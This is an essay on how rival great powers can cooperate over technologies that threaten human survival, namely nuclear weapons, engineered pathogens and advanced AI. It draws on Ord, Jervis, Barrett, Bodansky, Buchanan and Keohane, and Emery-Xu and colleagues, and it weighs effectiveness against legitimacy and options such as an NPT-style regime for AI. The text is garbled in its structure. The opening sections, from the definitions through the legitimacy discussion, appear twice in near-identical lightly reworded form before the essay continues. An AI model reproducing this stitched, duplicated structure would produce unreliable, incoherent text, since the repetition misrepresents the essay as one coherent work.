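# Cooperation between rival great powers on technologies that could threaten human survival

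## Why rivals need agreements, and two standards for choosing them

Great powers are states with worldwide interests and the military strength to defend them. Since 1945 they have both competed and negotiated over technologies whose use or failure could kill humanity or permanently ruin its prospects: nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and, more recently, advanced AI. The term "cooperation framework" covers all the resulting arrangements, from a hotline between two capitals to a treaty with inspectors. These negotiations are unusual because the parties are rivals, each of which treats the other's gain in power as a threat to its own security.

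Suppose two such rivals are building a weapon that might kill everyone, and their diplomats have drafted two agreements. The first is a modest deal that requires advance notice of tests, sets a cap a little below what each side had planned, and allows a few inspections. Both governments would keep it. The second is open to every state, binds all of them equally, and commits them to abolish the weapon, but neither rival would sign it.

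This example makes the choice look somewhat too easy, because modest deals often require only what the parties would have done anyway, and a treaty that the great powers shun may still change what other governments will tolerate. Negotiators face less stark versions of this choice, and to make it they need some standard for what counts as a good agreement.

### What makes a technology existential

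In *The Precipice Revisited*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses "existential risk" to cover human extinction and anything else that would permanently destroy humanity's potential. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, likewise includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. It distinguishes existential risk from global catastrophic risk, a looser term for events that seriously damage human well-being worldwide. Covid fits the looser term, but Ord does not count it as an existential risk, even though he thinks it may have killed more than 25 million people.

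The threat that nuclear weapons pose to human survival is less clear than most people assume. Ord knows of no scientific pathway by which an all-out war with current arsenals would lead to extinction, nor of any solid account of how it would permanently end civilisation, though he thinks the arsenals will probably grow. With pathogens, he worries about research that makes them deadlier or more transmissible, laboratories' poor record of containing them, and the growing number of people with the skill to build one. Part of his concern about AI is that developers racing to be first cut corners on safety. The evidence for existential risk is therefore stronger for some of these technologies than for others.

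### Rivalry as a risk and as a risk factor

Thomson (2023), a former diplomat who directs the European Leadership Network, a group working to prevent war in Europe, argued that great-power competition is dangerous in two ways. It could lead to a war that is itself the catastrophe, and it is a risk factor, meaning a condition that makes other disasters more likely, as smoking does for several diseases. Great powers invent the dangerous technologies, are the states most likely to deploy them, and get into confrontations where they might use them. They can also block everyone else's efforts at control. Ord had already judged such competition a greater driver of existential risk than all natural risks together, and Thomson called it the greatest single driver of the risks that humans create.

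These are judgments, and Thomson said he was offering a practitioner's view, not rigorous analysis. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, explains more of the mechanism in its *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*. Competition leads governments to race for military superiority, grow paranoid about each other's intentions and build secretive bureaucracies. This may lead to more war, more accidents and a wider spread of dangerous technology. The researchers are very uncertain about the size of these effects and, for some of them, even the direction. For instance, tension might also push governments to fund defences they would otherwise neglect.

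If the risk-factor claim is roughly right, better relations between two or three governments would make several technologies safer at once, which 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* describes as leverage. Thomson likewise concluded that only a few states need to act, because they control most of the danger. He also thought the task was getting harder. In his deliberately simple version, there was one risk and two actors after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Now nine states have nuclear weapons, and many newer technologies, from deepfakes to hypersonic weapons, could affect their decisions in a crisis.

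### Nobody to enforce the bargain

Courts can enforce contracts within a country, but no court or police force can make the United States, China or Russia keep an agreement. Barrett observes in the *Duke Environmental Law & Policy Forum* that no government has to join a treaty, and that often nobody can force a government that has joined to comply. An agreement between great powers therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party would rather keep it than break it.

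Jervis (1978) explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* why peaceful intentions aren't enough to keep rivals from arming against each other. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe, so both arm. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours. But before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that could do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Germany's trade and colonies were therefore vulnerable whatever Britain intended.

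Leaders who fail to see the security dilemma make it worse. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the US Secretary of State, told a Senate committee that only a would-be aggressor had reason to fear the NATO treaty. By that reasoning, a Soviet protest would prove that the Soviets planned aggression. Jervis also described the opposite mistake, made by British leaders in the 1930s who were anxious not to repeat 1914 and treated Hitler as an insecure leader with limited, legitimate grievances. Much of the dispute over agreements with rivals is about which of these mistakes a government is more likely to be making, and theory alone cannot settle that.

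Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Before 1914, most European leaders believed that a quick offensive would win, so each side felt pressure to strike first. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. When defensive tools are distinct from offensive ones, a state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours. Ord's preferred measures against pandemics, cleaner indoor air and genetic sequencing to detect unfamiliar pathogens, seem to be distinctly defensive.

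Two stories from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, illustrate different reasons why cooperation fails. In the stag hunt, which comes from Rousseau, hunters who all stay at their posts will catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, so the only reason to leave is doubt that the others will stay.

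In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately, and each gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does. If both inform, both do worse than if both had stayed silent. Trust does not solve the problem, because even a suspect who is certain of his partner's silence gains by informing. Informing is therefore the rational choice in a single round, but if the game goes on indefinitely, the prospect of future cooperation gives each player a reason to stay silent.

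Officials do reason like this. Jervis quotes a British army officer's 1903 memorandum on rival British and Russian railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, they would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. The officer recommended building. He did not list the option in which neither side built, which agreements exist to create.

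A framework can change such calculations. In a stag hunt, it may be enough to let each side see that the other is still cooperating, but in a prisoner's dilemma the terms must also reduce what each side could gain by cheating. (Whether the threat of extinction turns one game into the other is disputed.) Jervis recommended inspection, and dividing a large bargain into small steps so that a single betrayal does little harm. He also saw a case for making one's rival less vulnerable. Around 1960 some American analysts argued that both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles against attack, because a government that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. None of these measures, even perfect inspection, can guarantee that the next leader will want what the current one wants.

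Scholars of international relations disagree about how far such devices can go. *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks*, an essay by a doctoral student in the field, sets out the main schools:

- Realists expect cheating, and they expect each government to ask whether its rival gains more from a deal than it does.
- Institutionalists answer that repeated dealings let governments punish cheats, for example by linking arms limits to tariffs.
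- Constructivists hold that the national interest itself changes. Governments once thought colonies essential to theirs, and few do now.

The essay advises working with states as they are and asking them to give up as little power as possible. It also recommends trying to shape the norms by which states define their interests, which is a rather different project.

### Effectiveness: who joins, what they give up, whether they comply

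Effectiveness is the reduction in danger that a framework causes, compared with what would have happened without it. The legal scholar Daniel Bodansky, in Carnegie Council's *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter* (2015), makes it depend on participation, ambition and compliance. Ambition should count only what the terms demand beyond what states would have done anyway. It helps to treat the three as a product:

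effectiveness = participation × ambition × compliance

If any of the three factors is zero, their product is zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rivals account for 90 percent of the danger, the modest deal cuts their share by a fifth, and both comply fully. The deal then reduces the total danger by 18 percent (0.9 × 0.2 × 1). The universal treaty requires abolition, but its signatories account for only 2 percent of the danger, so even full compliance reduces the total by 2 percent. If the modest deal instead cut the rivals' share by just 1 percent from what it would have been without a deal, it would reduce the total by 0.9 percent, less than the treaty would. A deal may be easy to keep because it changes little, so easy compliance is weak evidence in its favour.

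The formula assumes that danger can be divided into national shares, which may not be true of pathogens. One careless laboratory in a small country could undo the benefit of everyone else's caution. In a weakest-link problem like this, safety depends on the least careful participant, so the last state to join can matter far more than its size suggests.

Raising one factor can lower another. Bodansky argued that making a commitment legally binding probably improves compliance, because legislatures have to approve it and breaking it does more damage to a country's reputation. But binding targets were part of the reason the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, and more countries arguably made pledges under the later Copenhagen Accord because it did not bind them. The Helsinki declaration of 1975 had no legal force, yet its regular review conferences made it one of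 the most successful human rights instruments. Bodansky conceded that nobody had isolated the effect of legal form. Political scientists call the difficulty of raising every factor at once the "effectiveness trilemma". *Participation, ambition and compliance* (2020) applies the term to the Paris Agreement, which has nearly universal membership but relies on voluntary pledges that critics find too weak.

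The trade-off may be less strict than the word "trilemma" implies. Bernauer's *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms* describes a school of research which holds that governments avoid such all-or-nothing choices by fine-tuning a treaty's design, but notes that this research had not systematically addressed the tension between depth and participation. NYU CIC's *What Makes International Agreements Work* describes one common device, which is to let some states accept deep obligations while others accept shallow ones.

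Most of this evidence comes from environmental treaties, and it applies imperfectly to agreements on dangerous technologies. A government that misses an emissions target harms others slowly and visibly, but a secret weapons programme may give a country a decisive lead before anyone can respond. Compliance therefore matters more in these agreements.

### Legitimacy and the ideals behind it

The other standard is whether a framework deserves obedience. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish two meanings of legitimacy: actually having the right to rule, and being widely believed to have it. Here, legitimacy means the belief that a rule ought to be obeyed because it was made fairly and by those entitled to make it. Whether that belief is justified is a moral question, which people answer by appealing to several ideals.

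Universal membership means that every state may join and help write the rules. Equal obligations bind strong and weak states alike. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 falls short of this, since it recognises five nuclear-armed states and forbids nuclear weapons to every other member. A third ideal gives a voice to the people at risk, including those whose governments have no part in the technology. Respect for human rights limits what a framework may do, and perhaps whom it may include. Disarmament as a goal means that the parties aim to eliminate the danger, not just manage it.

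These ideals can conflict. Buchanan and Keohane reject the requirement that every state consent, because it would give "a legitimacy veto to tyrannies". They also reject an equal say for everyone in the world, because the world lacks a global public and the institutions through which people could exercise that say. They propose a lower standard, under which an institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, must do more good than the available alternatives, and must operate with integrity. They presume that it also needs the continuing consent of democratic states. They argue that demanding full justice would be self-defeating, because progress towards justice needs working institutions.

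They wrote about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which differ from a bargain between two nuclear powers. A deal that restrains only its signatories needs little justification to outsiders. But once the signatories use it to decide who else may have a technology, their right to do so is again in question.

### Where the two standards agree and where they part

The two standards often favor the same agreement. Buchanan and Keohane point out that a moral commitment can hold an institution together when states' interests shift or threats lose credibility. A government that thinks a rule is fair has one more reason to keep it after it stops being convenient. Where danger is spread across many countries, as with pathogens, inspectors need the cooperation of states that could refuse, and those states may cooperate only if they get a fair hearing.

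The two standards conflict when a few states control most of the danger and object to the terms that would make an agreement fair. Including more states can then weaken the agreement's terms, and equal obligations can drive away the parties whose restraint matters most. Disarmament is the hardest case. Thomson argued that if any one owner of an existential capability refuses to give it up, none of the others will give up theirs. Human rights raise another kind of conflict. Thomson asked what the ethics are of working with an accused war criminal to reduce existential risk. I suspect most people can't answer that as quickly as someone who judges only by effectiveness.

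## Why rivals need agreements, and two standards for choosing them

Great powers are states with worldwide interests and the military strength to defend them. Since 1945 they have both competed and negotiated over technologies whose use or failure could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects: nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and, more recently, advanced AI. The term "cooperation framework" covers all the resulting arrangements, from a hotline between two capitals to a treaty with inspectors. These negotiations are unusual because the parties are rivals, and each treats the other's gain in power as a threat to its own security.

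Suppose two such rivals are building a weapon that might kill everyone, and their diplomats have two draft agreements. The first is modest. It requires advance notice of tests, a cap a little below what each side had planned, and a few inspections, and both governments would keep it. The second is open to every state and binds all of them equally to abolish the weapon, but neither rival would sign it.

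This example makes the choice look a little easier than it is. Modest deals often require only what the parties were going to do anyway, and a treaty that the great powers refuse to join may still change what other governments will tolerate. Negotiators do face less stark versions of this choice, though, and to make it they need a standard for judging agreements.

### What makes a technology existential

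The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, uses "existential risk" to cover human extinction and anything else that would permanently destroy humanity's potential. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, likewise includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. It distinguishes existential risk from global catastrophic risk, a looser term for events that seriously damage human well-being worldwide. Covid fits the looser term, but Ord does not count it as an existential risk, even though he thinks it may have killed more than 25 million people.

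It is less clear than most people assume that nuclear weapons threaten human survival. Ord knows of no scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to extinction, nor of any solid account of how such a war would permanently end civilisation, though he says the arsenals will probably grow. With pathogens, he worries about research that makes them deadlier or more transmissible, laboratories' poor record of containing them, and the growing number of people with the skill to build one. With AI, he worries partly that developers racing to be first will cut corners on safety. The evidence that these technologies could pose an existential threat is therefore stronger for some than for others.

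### Rivalry as a risk and as a risk factor

Thomson (2023), a former diplomat who directs the European Leadership Network, a group working to prevent war in Europe, argued that great-power competition is dangerous in two ways. It could lead to a war that is itself the catastrophe, and it is a risk factor, meaning a condition that makes other disasters more likely, as smoking does for several diseases. Great powers invent the dangerous technologies, are the states most likely to deploy them, and get into confrontations where they might use them. They can also block other countries' attempts to control these technologies. Ord had already judged that such competition contributes more to existential risk than all natural risks combined. Thomson called it the greatest single driver of the risks that humans create.

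These are judgments, and Thomson said he was offering a practitioner's view, not a rigorous analysis. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, explains the mechanism in more detail in its *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*. Competition leads governments to race for military superiority, grow paranoid about each other's intentions and build secretive bureaucracies. The result may be more war, more accidents and a wider spread of dangerous technology. The researchers are very uncertain about the size of these effects and, for some, even the direction. For instance, tension might also push governments to fund defences they would otherwise neglect.

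If the risk-factor claim is roughly right, better relations between two or three governments would make several technologies safer at once. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* describes this effect as leverage. Thomson similarly concluded that only a few states need to act, since very few control most of the danger. He also thought the job was getting harder. He deliberately simplified the situation after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to one risk and two actors. Now there are nine nuclear-armed states, and a range of newer technologies could affect their decisions in a crisis.

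### Nobody to enforce the bargain

Someone who breaks a contract inside a country can end up in court, but no court or police force has authority over the United States, China or Russia. Barrett, writing in the *Duke Environmental Law & Policy Forum*, observes that no government has to join a treaty, and often nobody can force a government that has joined to comply. An agreement between great powers therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it even though no higher authority can compel it to.

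Rival states can't rely on peaceful intentions alone, as *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains. A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe, so that both arm. Bars on a house's windows protect it without threatening the neighbours. But Britain before the First World War needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that could do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Germany's trade and colonies were therefore vulnerable whatever Britain intended.

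Leaders who fail to see the security dilemma make it worse. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the US Secretary of State, told a Senate committee that only a would-be aggressor had reason to fear the NATO treaty. By that reasoning, a Soviet protest proved that the Soviets planned aggression. Jervis also described the opposite mistake. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of how they understood the origins of the First World War. Much of the debate over agreements with rivals is about which of these errors a government is more likely to be making, and theory alone cannot settle that.

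Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Trenches and machine guns favoured defence in the First World War, but before 1914 European leaders believed that a quick offensive would win, so each side felt pressure to strike first. When defensive tools are distinct from offensive ones, a state can protect itself without frightening its neighbours. Some of Ord's favourite measures against pandemics, cleaner indoor air and genetic sequencing that detects unfamiliar pathogens, seem to be distinctly defensive.

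Two stories from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, illustrate different reasons cooperation fails. The first is Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters who all stay at their posts will catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit, so the only good reason to leave is doubt that the others will stay.

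In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately, and each gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does. If both inform, both do worse than if both had kept quiet. Trust does not solve this dilemma, because even a suspect who is certain the other will keep quiet gains by informing. In a single round, the rational choice is to inform, but if the game goes on indefinitely, the prospect of future cooperation gives each player a reason to keep quiet.

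Officials do reason this way. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on rival British and Russian railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, they would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. The memorandum's author favoured building. He never listed the outcome in which neither side built, which is the one an agreement is meant to bring about.

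A framework can change such calculations. In a stag hunt, it may be enough to let each side see that the other is still cooperating. In a prisoner's dilemma, the terms must also reduce what a side can gain by cheating. (Whether the threat of extinction turns one game into the other is a separate dispute.) Jervis saw value in inspection, and in breaking a large bargain into small steps so that a betrayal at any one of them does little harm. He also saw a case for making one's rival less vulnerable. Around 1960, some American analysts argued that both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles against attack, since a government that can survive a rival's cheating can wait and see. But none of these measures, not even perfect inspection, can guarantee that the next leader will want what the current one wants.

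Scholars of international relations disagree about how much such devices can achieve. *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks*, an essay by a doctoral student, sets out the main schools. Realists expect governments to cheat and to ask whether a rival gains more from a deal than they do. Institutionalists answer that repeated dealings let governments punish cheats, for example by linking arms limits to tariffs. Constructivists hold that national interests change. Governments once thought colonies essential to theirs, and few do now. The essay advises working with states as they are and asking them to give up as little power as possible. It also recommends a rather different approach, which is to try to shape the norms by which states define their interests.

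### Effectiveness: who joins, what they give up, whether they comply

Effectiveness is the reduction in danger that a framework causes, compared with what would have happened without it. The legal scholar Daniel Bodansky, in Carnegie Council's *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter* (2015), makes it depend on participation, ambition and compliance. Ambition should count only what the terms demand beyond what states would have done anyway. It helps to treat the three as a product:

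effectiveness = participation × ambition × compliance

The three factors are multiplied, so a zero in any of them makes the total zero. In an invented example, the rivals account for 90 percent of the danger, and the modest deal cuts their share by a fifth. If both comply fully, the total danger falls by 18 percent (0.9 × 0.2 × 1). The universal treaty demands abolition, but its signatories account for only 2 percent of the danger, so even perfect compliance yields a 2 percent reduction. If the modest deal instead cut the rivals' share by only 1 percent from what it would have been without the deal, its effect would fall to 0.9 percent, less than the treaty's. A deal that changes so little is easy to keep, so ease of compliance is weak evidence in a deal's favour.

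The formula depends on dividing danger neatly into national shares, which may not be possible with pathogens. One careless laboratory in a small country could undo the benefit of everyone else's caution. In this kind of weakest-link problem, safety depends on the least careful participant, so the last state to join can matter far more than its size suggests.

Raising one factor can lower another. Bodansky argued that making a commitment legally binding probably improves compliance, because legislatures usually have to approve it and breaking it does more damage to a country's reputation. But binding targets were part of the reason the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, and more countries arguably made pledges under the later Copenhagen Accord because it did not bind them. The Helsinki declaration of 1975 had no legal force, yet its regular review conferences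 made it one of the most successful human rights instruments. Bodansky conceded that nobody had isolated the effect of legal form. The general difficulty is called the "effectiveness trilemma". *Participation, ambition and compliance* (2020) applies it to the Paris Agreement, which has universal participation but voluntary pledges that critics find too weak.

The trade-off may be less strict than the word "trilemma" implies. Bernauer's *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms* describes a school of research which holds that governments avoid such all-or-nothing choices by fine-tuning a treaty's design, though this research had not systematically addressed the tension between depth and participation. NYU CIC's *What Makes International Agreements Work* describes a common way to do this, which is to let some states accept deep obligations while others accept shallow ones.

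Most of this evidence comes from environmental treaties, and it applies imperfectly to dangerous technologies. A government that misses an emissions target harms others slowly and fairly visibly, whereas a secret weapons programme may give a government a decisive lead before anyone can respond. Compliance therefore has to matter more in agreements on these technologies.

### Legitimacy and the ideals behind it

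The other standard is whether a framework deserves obedience. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes having the right to rule from being widely believed to have it. Legitimacy here means the belief that those entitled to make a rule made it fairly and that states should therefore obey it. Whether this belief is right is a moral question, which people answer by appealing to several ideals.

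Universal membership means that every state may join and help write the rules. Equal obligations bind strong and weak states alike. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 falls short of this standard, since it recognises five nuclear-armed states and bars every other member from having nuclear weapons. Another ideal is to give a voice to the people at risk, including those whose governments have no part in the technology. Respect for human rights limits what a framework may do, and perhaps whom it may include. Disarmament as a goal means that the parties aim to eliminate the danger rather than just manage it.

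These ideals can conflict. Buchanan and Keohane reject the requirement that every state consent, because it would give "a legitimacy veto to tyrannies". They also reject the requirement that everyone in the world have an equal say, because no global public or institutions exist through which people could exercise it. Their own, lower standard requires that an institution not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, that it bring a comparative benefit, and that it have integrity. They presume that it also needs the continuing consent of democratic states. They argue that demanding full justice would be self-defeating, because progress towards justice needs working institutions.

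They wrote about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which differ from a bargain between two nuclear powers. A deal that restrains only its signatories needs little justification to outsiders. But once the signatories use it to decide who else may have a technology, outsiders have reason to ask whether they have the right to do so.

### Where the two standards agree and where they part

The two standards often agree. Buchanan and Keohane point out that self-interest shifts with circumstances and threats lose credibility, but moral commitments can preserve support for an institution when these things happen. A government that thinks a rule is fair has one more reason to keep it after it stops being convenient. Where many countries share control of a danger, as with pathogens, inspectors need help from states that could refuse, and those states may help only if they get a fair hearing.

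The two standards conflict when a few states control most of the danger and object to the terms that would make an agreement fair. Including more states can then weaken the agreement's demands, and equal obligations can drive away the parties whose restraint matters most. Disarmament is the hardest case. Thomson argued that no owner of an existential capability will give it up if any other owner refuses to. Human rights raise a different difficulty, and Thomson asked about the ethics of working with an accused war criminal to reduce existential risk. Anyone who judges by effectiveness alone would accept such cooperation if it reduced the risk, but that answer may be too quick.

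There are four competing views on what to do. Some people would choose whichever agreement the rivals will keep, however narrow or unequal it is. Advocates of multilateralism think all states should help make the rules on a shared danger and be bound by them. Others think the danger is so great that only international control of the technology or an outright ban would be enough. A fourth group has little confidence in agreements and would rely on keeping a lead, denying rivals the technology and deterring its use.

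## The first view: choose the agreement that rivals will keep

The idea that enemies should sign agreements that both will keep took shape early in the Cold War. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, limit its violence if it comes, and reduce the cost of preparing for it. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, calls this the most generally accepted definition. It doesn't require fewer weapons, so it includes a hotline, or a deal under which both sides replace vulnerable missiles with ones that would survive a first strike.

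In an essay that *Dædalus* reprinted in 2005, Schelling wrote that a "vast new area" would open up once governments looked beyond disarmament. He argued that existing military policies could not guarantee security from a thermonuclear war, so even a government that cared only about its own citizens had reason to collaborate with its enemy.

Rivals can reach such deals without trusting each other. In September 1987, talks on a treaty to abolish land-based intermediate-range nuclear missiles had stalled. Ronald Reagan's advisers met with him and argued over how much inspection to demand and whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Three months later, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty. Vaynman thinks the advisers' doubts probably helped, because a government won't sign a treaty if it is sure its rival will cheat, and has little need for one if it is sure its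 rival will show restraint.

Deals like this are uncommon, though. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, making them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. Often there is no agreement that both rivals would keep.

### Few players and repeated dealings

Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), traced much of the cooperation and discord between states to three factors: how far their interests overlap, how much weight they give to future dealings, and how many states are involved.

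Whether a government keeps a deal can depend on how much it values the future. Suppose, for illustration, that mutual restraint is worth 3 a year to each government and an arms race is worth 1. Cheating on a restrained rival is worth 5 for one year, after which the rival arms too and the race never ends. If a government values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, keeping the deal is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total and cheating is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping the deal is at least as good whenever *d* is 0.5 or more, so even a fairly impatient government would keep it.

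This reasoning fails if the rival never gets the chance to retaliate. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, warn that a single violation might rule out retaliation if it involved AI powerful enough to transform whole economies, or nuclear weapons in a world that had none. In the example, a government that cheated would then collect 5 every year instead of 3, so it would gain by cheating however patient it was. Agreements on such technologies must leave a response window, which is enough time to act between detecting a violation and being decisively overtaken.

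Enforcement is easier with only two parties, because each knows who broke the deal and can punish the other without hurting bystanders. But unequal gains are harder to accept, because one side's gain over the other is a direct loss of position for the other, and there is no third state to make that loss matter less. Realists think institutionalists underrate the fear of such losses. *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, a realist critique, argues that institutionalists misunderstand why states without a common authority are reluctant to cooperate.

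Charles Glaser's "Realists as Optimists" (1994) accepts the realist premise that states look after their own security, but draws a more hopeful conclusion from it. He argues there, and again in *Structural Realism in a More Complex World* (2003), that a rational state should consider every means of making itself safer, including an arms race, restraint, and institutions that make cooperation less risky. Where the security dilemma makes arming self-defeating, restraint is a form of self-help. In Glaser's account, institutions reflect what states want rather than control them, but a state that failed to help build a useful one would be less secure.

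John Mearsheimer, a more pessimistic realist, objected that the theory in Glaser's 2010 book is normative, meaning that it tells states what they ought to do and does not explain what they actually do. This objection only partly matters to someone choosing between draft agreements, because they need advice. But they also have to predict whether a rival will keep a deal, and real governments may break a deal that rational governments would keep. Glaser accepted that realism must be supplemented with another theory when states misjudge their situation.

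### The Montreal Protocol as a model

Barrett's chief example of a self-enforcing treaty is the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and aerosol sprays. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. His models suggest that such wide membership is unusual for a treaty that requires as much of its members as this one did.

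CFC factories could have moved to countries that stayed out of the treaty, so members agreed to stop trading CFCs, and some products containing them, with non-members. If only a few countries had joined, the ban might have hurt members more than outsiders. The drafters therefore delayed the treaty's entry into force until at least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Once most large economies had joined, countries that stayed out lost access to their markets for these goods, and each new member gave the remaining outsiders another reason to join.

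Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund that paid the added cost of switching. China and India joined only after governments had agreed to create the fund. It also helped that chemical companies could sell replacements for CFCs, so no country had to give up refrigeration.

The trade restrictions have a fairly close parallel in AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which a state could import the most advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of AI developers. The supply chain makes this more plausible. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with between six and 59 for each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control. Belfield assumes that the most capable systems will continue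 to need enormous numbers of chips, and says the case for the proposal would be much weaker if they did not. The agreement would also give little leverage over a rival that learned to make its own chips.

The analogy is weakest on substitutes. A refrigerator works about as well with a different coolant, and a country that has switched loses nothing when its neighbour cheats. A weapon is valuable because it weakens a rival's position, so a government that gives it up while its rival cheats may lose a war. Money can make up for lost growth but not for a lost war. A small state can sometimes accept a powerful ally's protection in place of a weapon, which is partly why many have agreed to do without nuclear arms, but nobody can offer the United States or China the same protection.

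### Who governs, and at what stage

If great powers won't accept an ozone-style treaty for weapons, they may still accept something more limited. Emery-Xu and colleagues sort the options by who enforces the rules and at what stage the rules apply.

| Stage | Professions and firms enforce | National governments enforce | An international body enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Scientists agree on limits to research and shun colleagues who break them | States cap the technology at home and retaliate against states that don't | An agency monitors development and can stop it |
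| Spread to new owners | Researchers hold back dangerous findings | States deny the technology to outsiders | A single organisation controls the technology |
| Use | Experts promote good practice | States set standards and harmonise them with like-minded states | An organisation regulates use across borders |

People who think a technology is extremely dangerous usually want to intervene early, because that leaves more chances to catch a mistake. Early intervention can also be easier. For example, training an advanced AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so there are fewer developers to watch than users. But the rules a government wants depend on whether it knows who is winning. A state that cannot tell whether it will win a race has reason to limit the race and protect the losers. Once it is confident of winning, it may prefer rules that keep newcomers out.

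Professional norms work best when the experts agree and little money or power is at stake. At Asilomar in California in 1975, scientists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, and most of their field followed them. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that such norms would hold against national rivalry. They recall that many of the Viennese workers who marched for peace on May Day 1914 marched for war three months later. National standards have a similar weakness. France loses little if it protects its citizens' privacy and America does not, but a country that restrains its military research may fall behind its rivals.

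For states' military programmes, they consider only four options potentially viable:

- a non-proliferation regime with norms of use, which they call NPT+ after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty
- intrusive monitoring of development in every country, with either states or an international body enforcing the limits
- an international monopoly, in which one organisation controls the most advanced technology
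- hegemony, in which one actor gets so far ahead that nobody can catch up

NPT+ is closest to what the first view recommends. Under it, states that have the technology stop it from spreading, agree on rules or norms for their own use of it, and compensate those who go without, for instance by giving them access to its civilian benefits. For AI, this could mean letting people everywhere use a system over the internet while its developers keep the system itself.

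A non-proliferation regime suits powerful states because it protects their lead. Cheating also matters less, since the tenth state to get a weapon changes the balance of power much less than the first. Monitoring remains an obstacle, but watching goods cross borders is less intrusive than inspecting what a rival does at home. Non-proliferation still takes constant effort because firms want to sell to excluded countries, governments overlook violations by their friends, and pressure to relax controls grows as the threat seems to recede. After the Cold War, the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, the West's strict system of export controls.

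NPT+ does little about a race among its members, so it is enough only if their reasons for taking risks fade as the technology matures. Those reasons did fade with nuclear weapons. Once each superpower could retaliate after any attack, an extra warhead was worth little, and the two could agree to cut their arsenals. Nobody knows whether the same will happen with AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues call NPT+ the most feasible of the multilateral options, but they think it is too early to say which would be most effective.

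### Has a great power ever given up a weapon it could not replace?

They prefer NPT+ largely because they find no clear historical example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. If they are right, a treaty between the United States and China to stop developing advanced AI would have no precedent.

They discuss three apparent exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a class of weapons, but biological weapons could harm the side that used them, and nuclear weapons were a better deterrent. The Soviet Union flagrantly violated the convention anyway. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 kept nuclear weapons out of orbit when few people thought they would be useful there, and it restricted deployment, not development. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences that would not have changed the strategic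 balance, and the United States withdrew once such defences began to look viable.

The claim is hard to refute, partly because people judge whether a weapon was "powerful" or had a "ready substitute" afterwards, when the fact that governments gave it up can make it seem unimportant. Missile defence shows the problem. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a history of the motives behind such treaties, experts and the public widely condemned these defences by the late 1960s. Critics wanted limits because the technology might work. They worried that an effective shield would threaten the other side's ability to retaliate and so tempt both sides to shoot first in a crisis.

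Other treaties fit the claim less easily. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, then the main measure of naval power. But it capped numbers and tonnage without stopping research, navies put money into cruisers and submarines instead, and Japan later cheated and left. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a harder case because it bans development as well as possession, has intrusive inspections, and includes the United States, Russia and China. Emery-Xu and colleagues list it as a precedent for international verification. It fits their rule only if these countries had other weapons that served as well or better, which they probably did.

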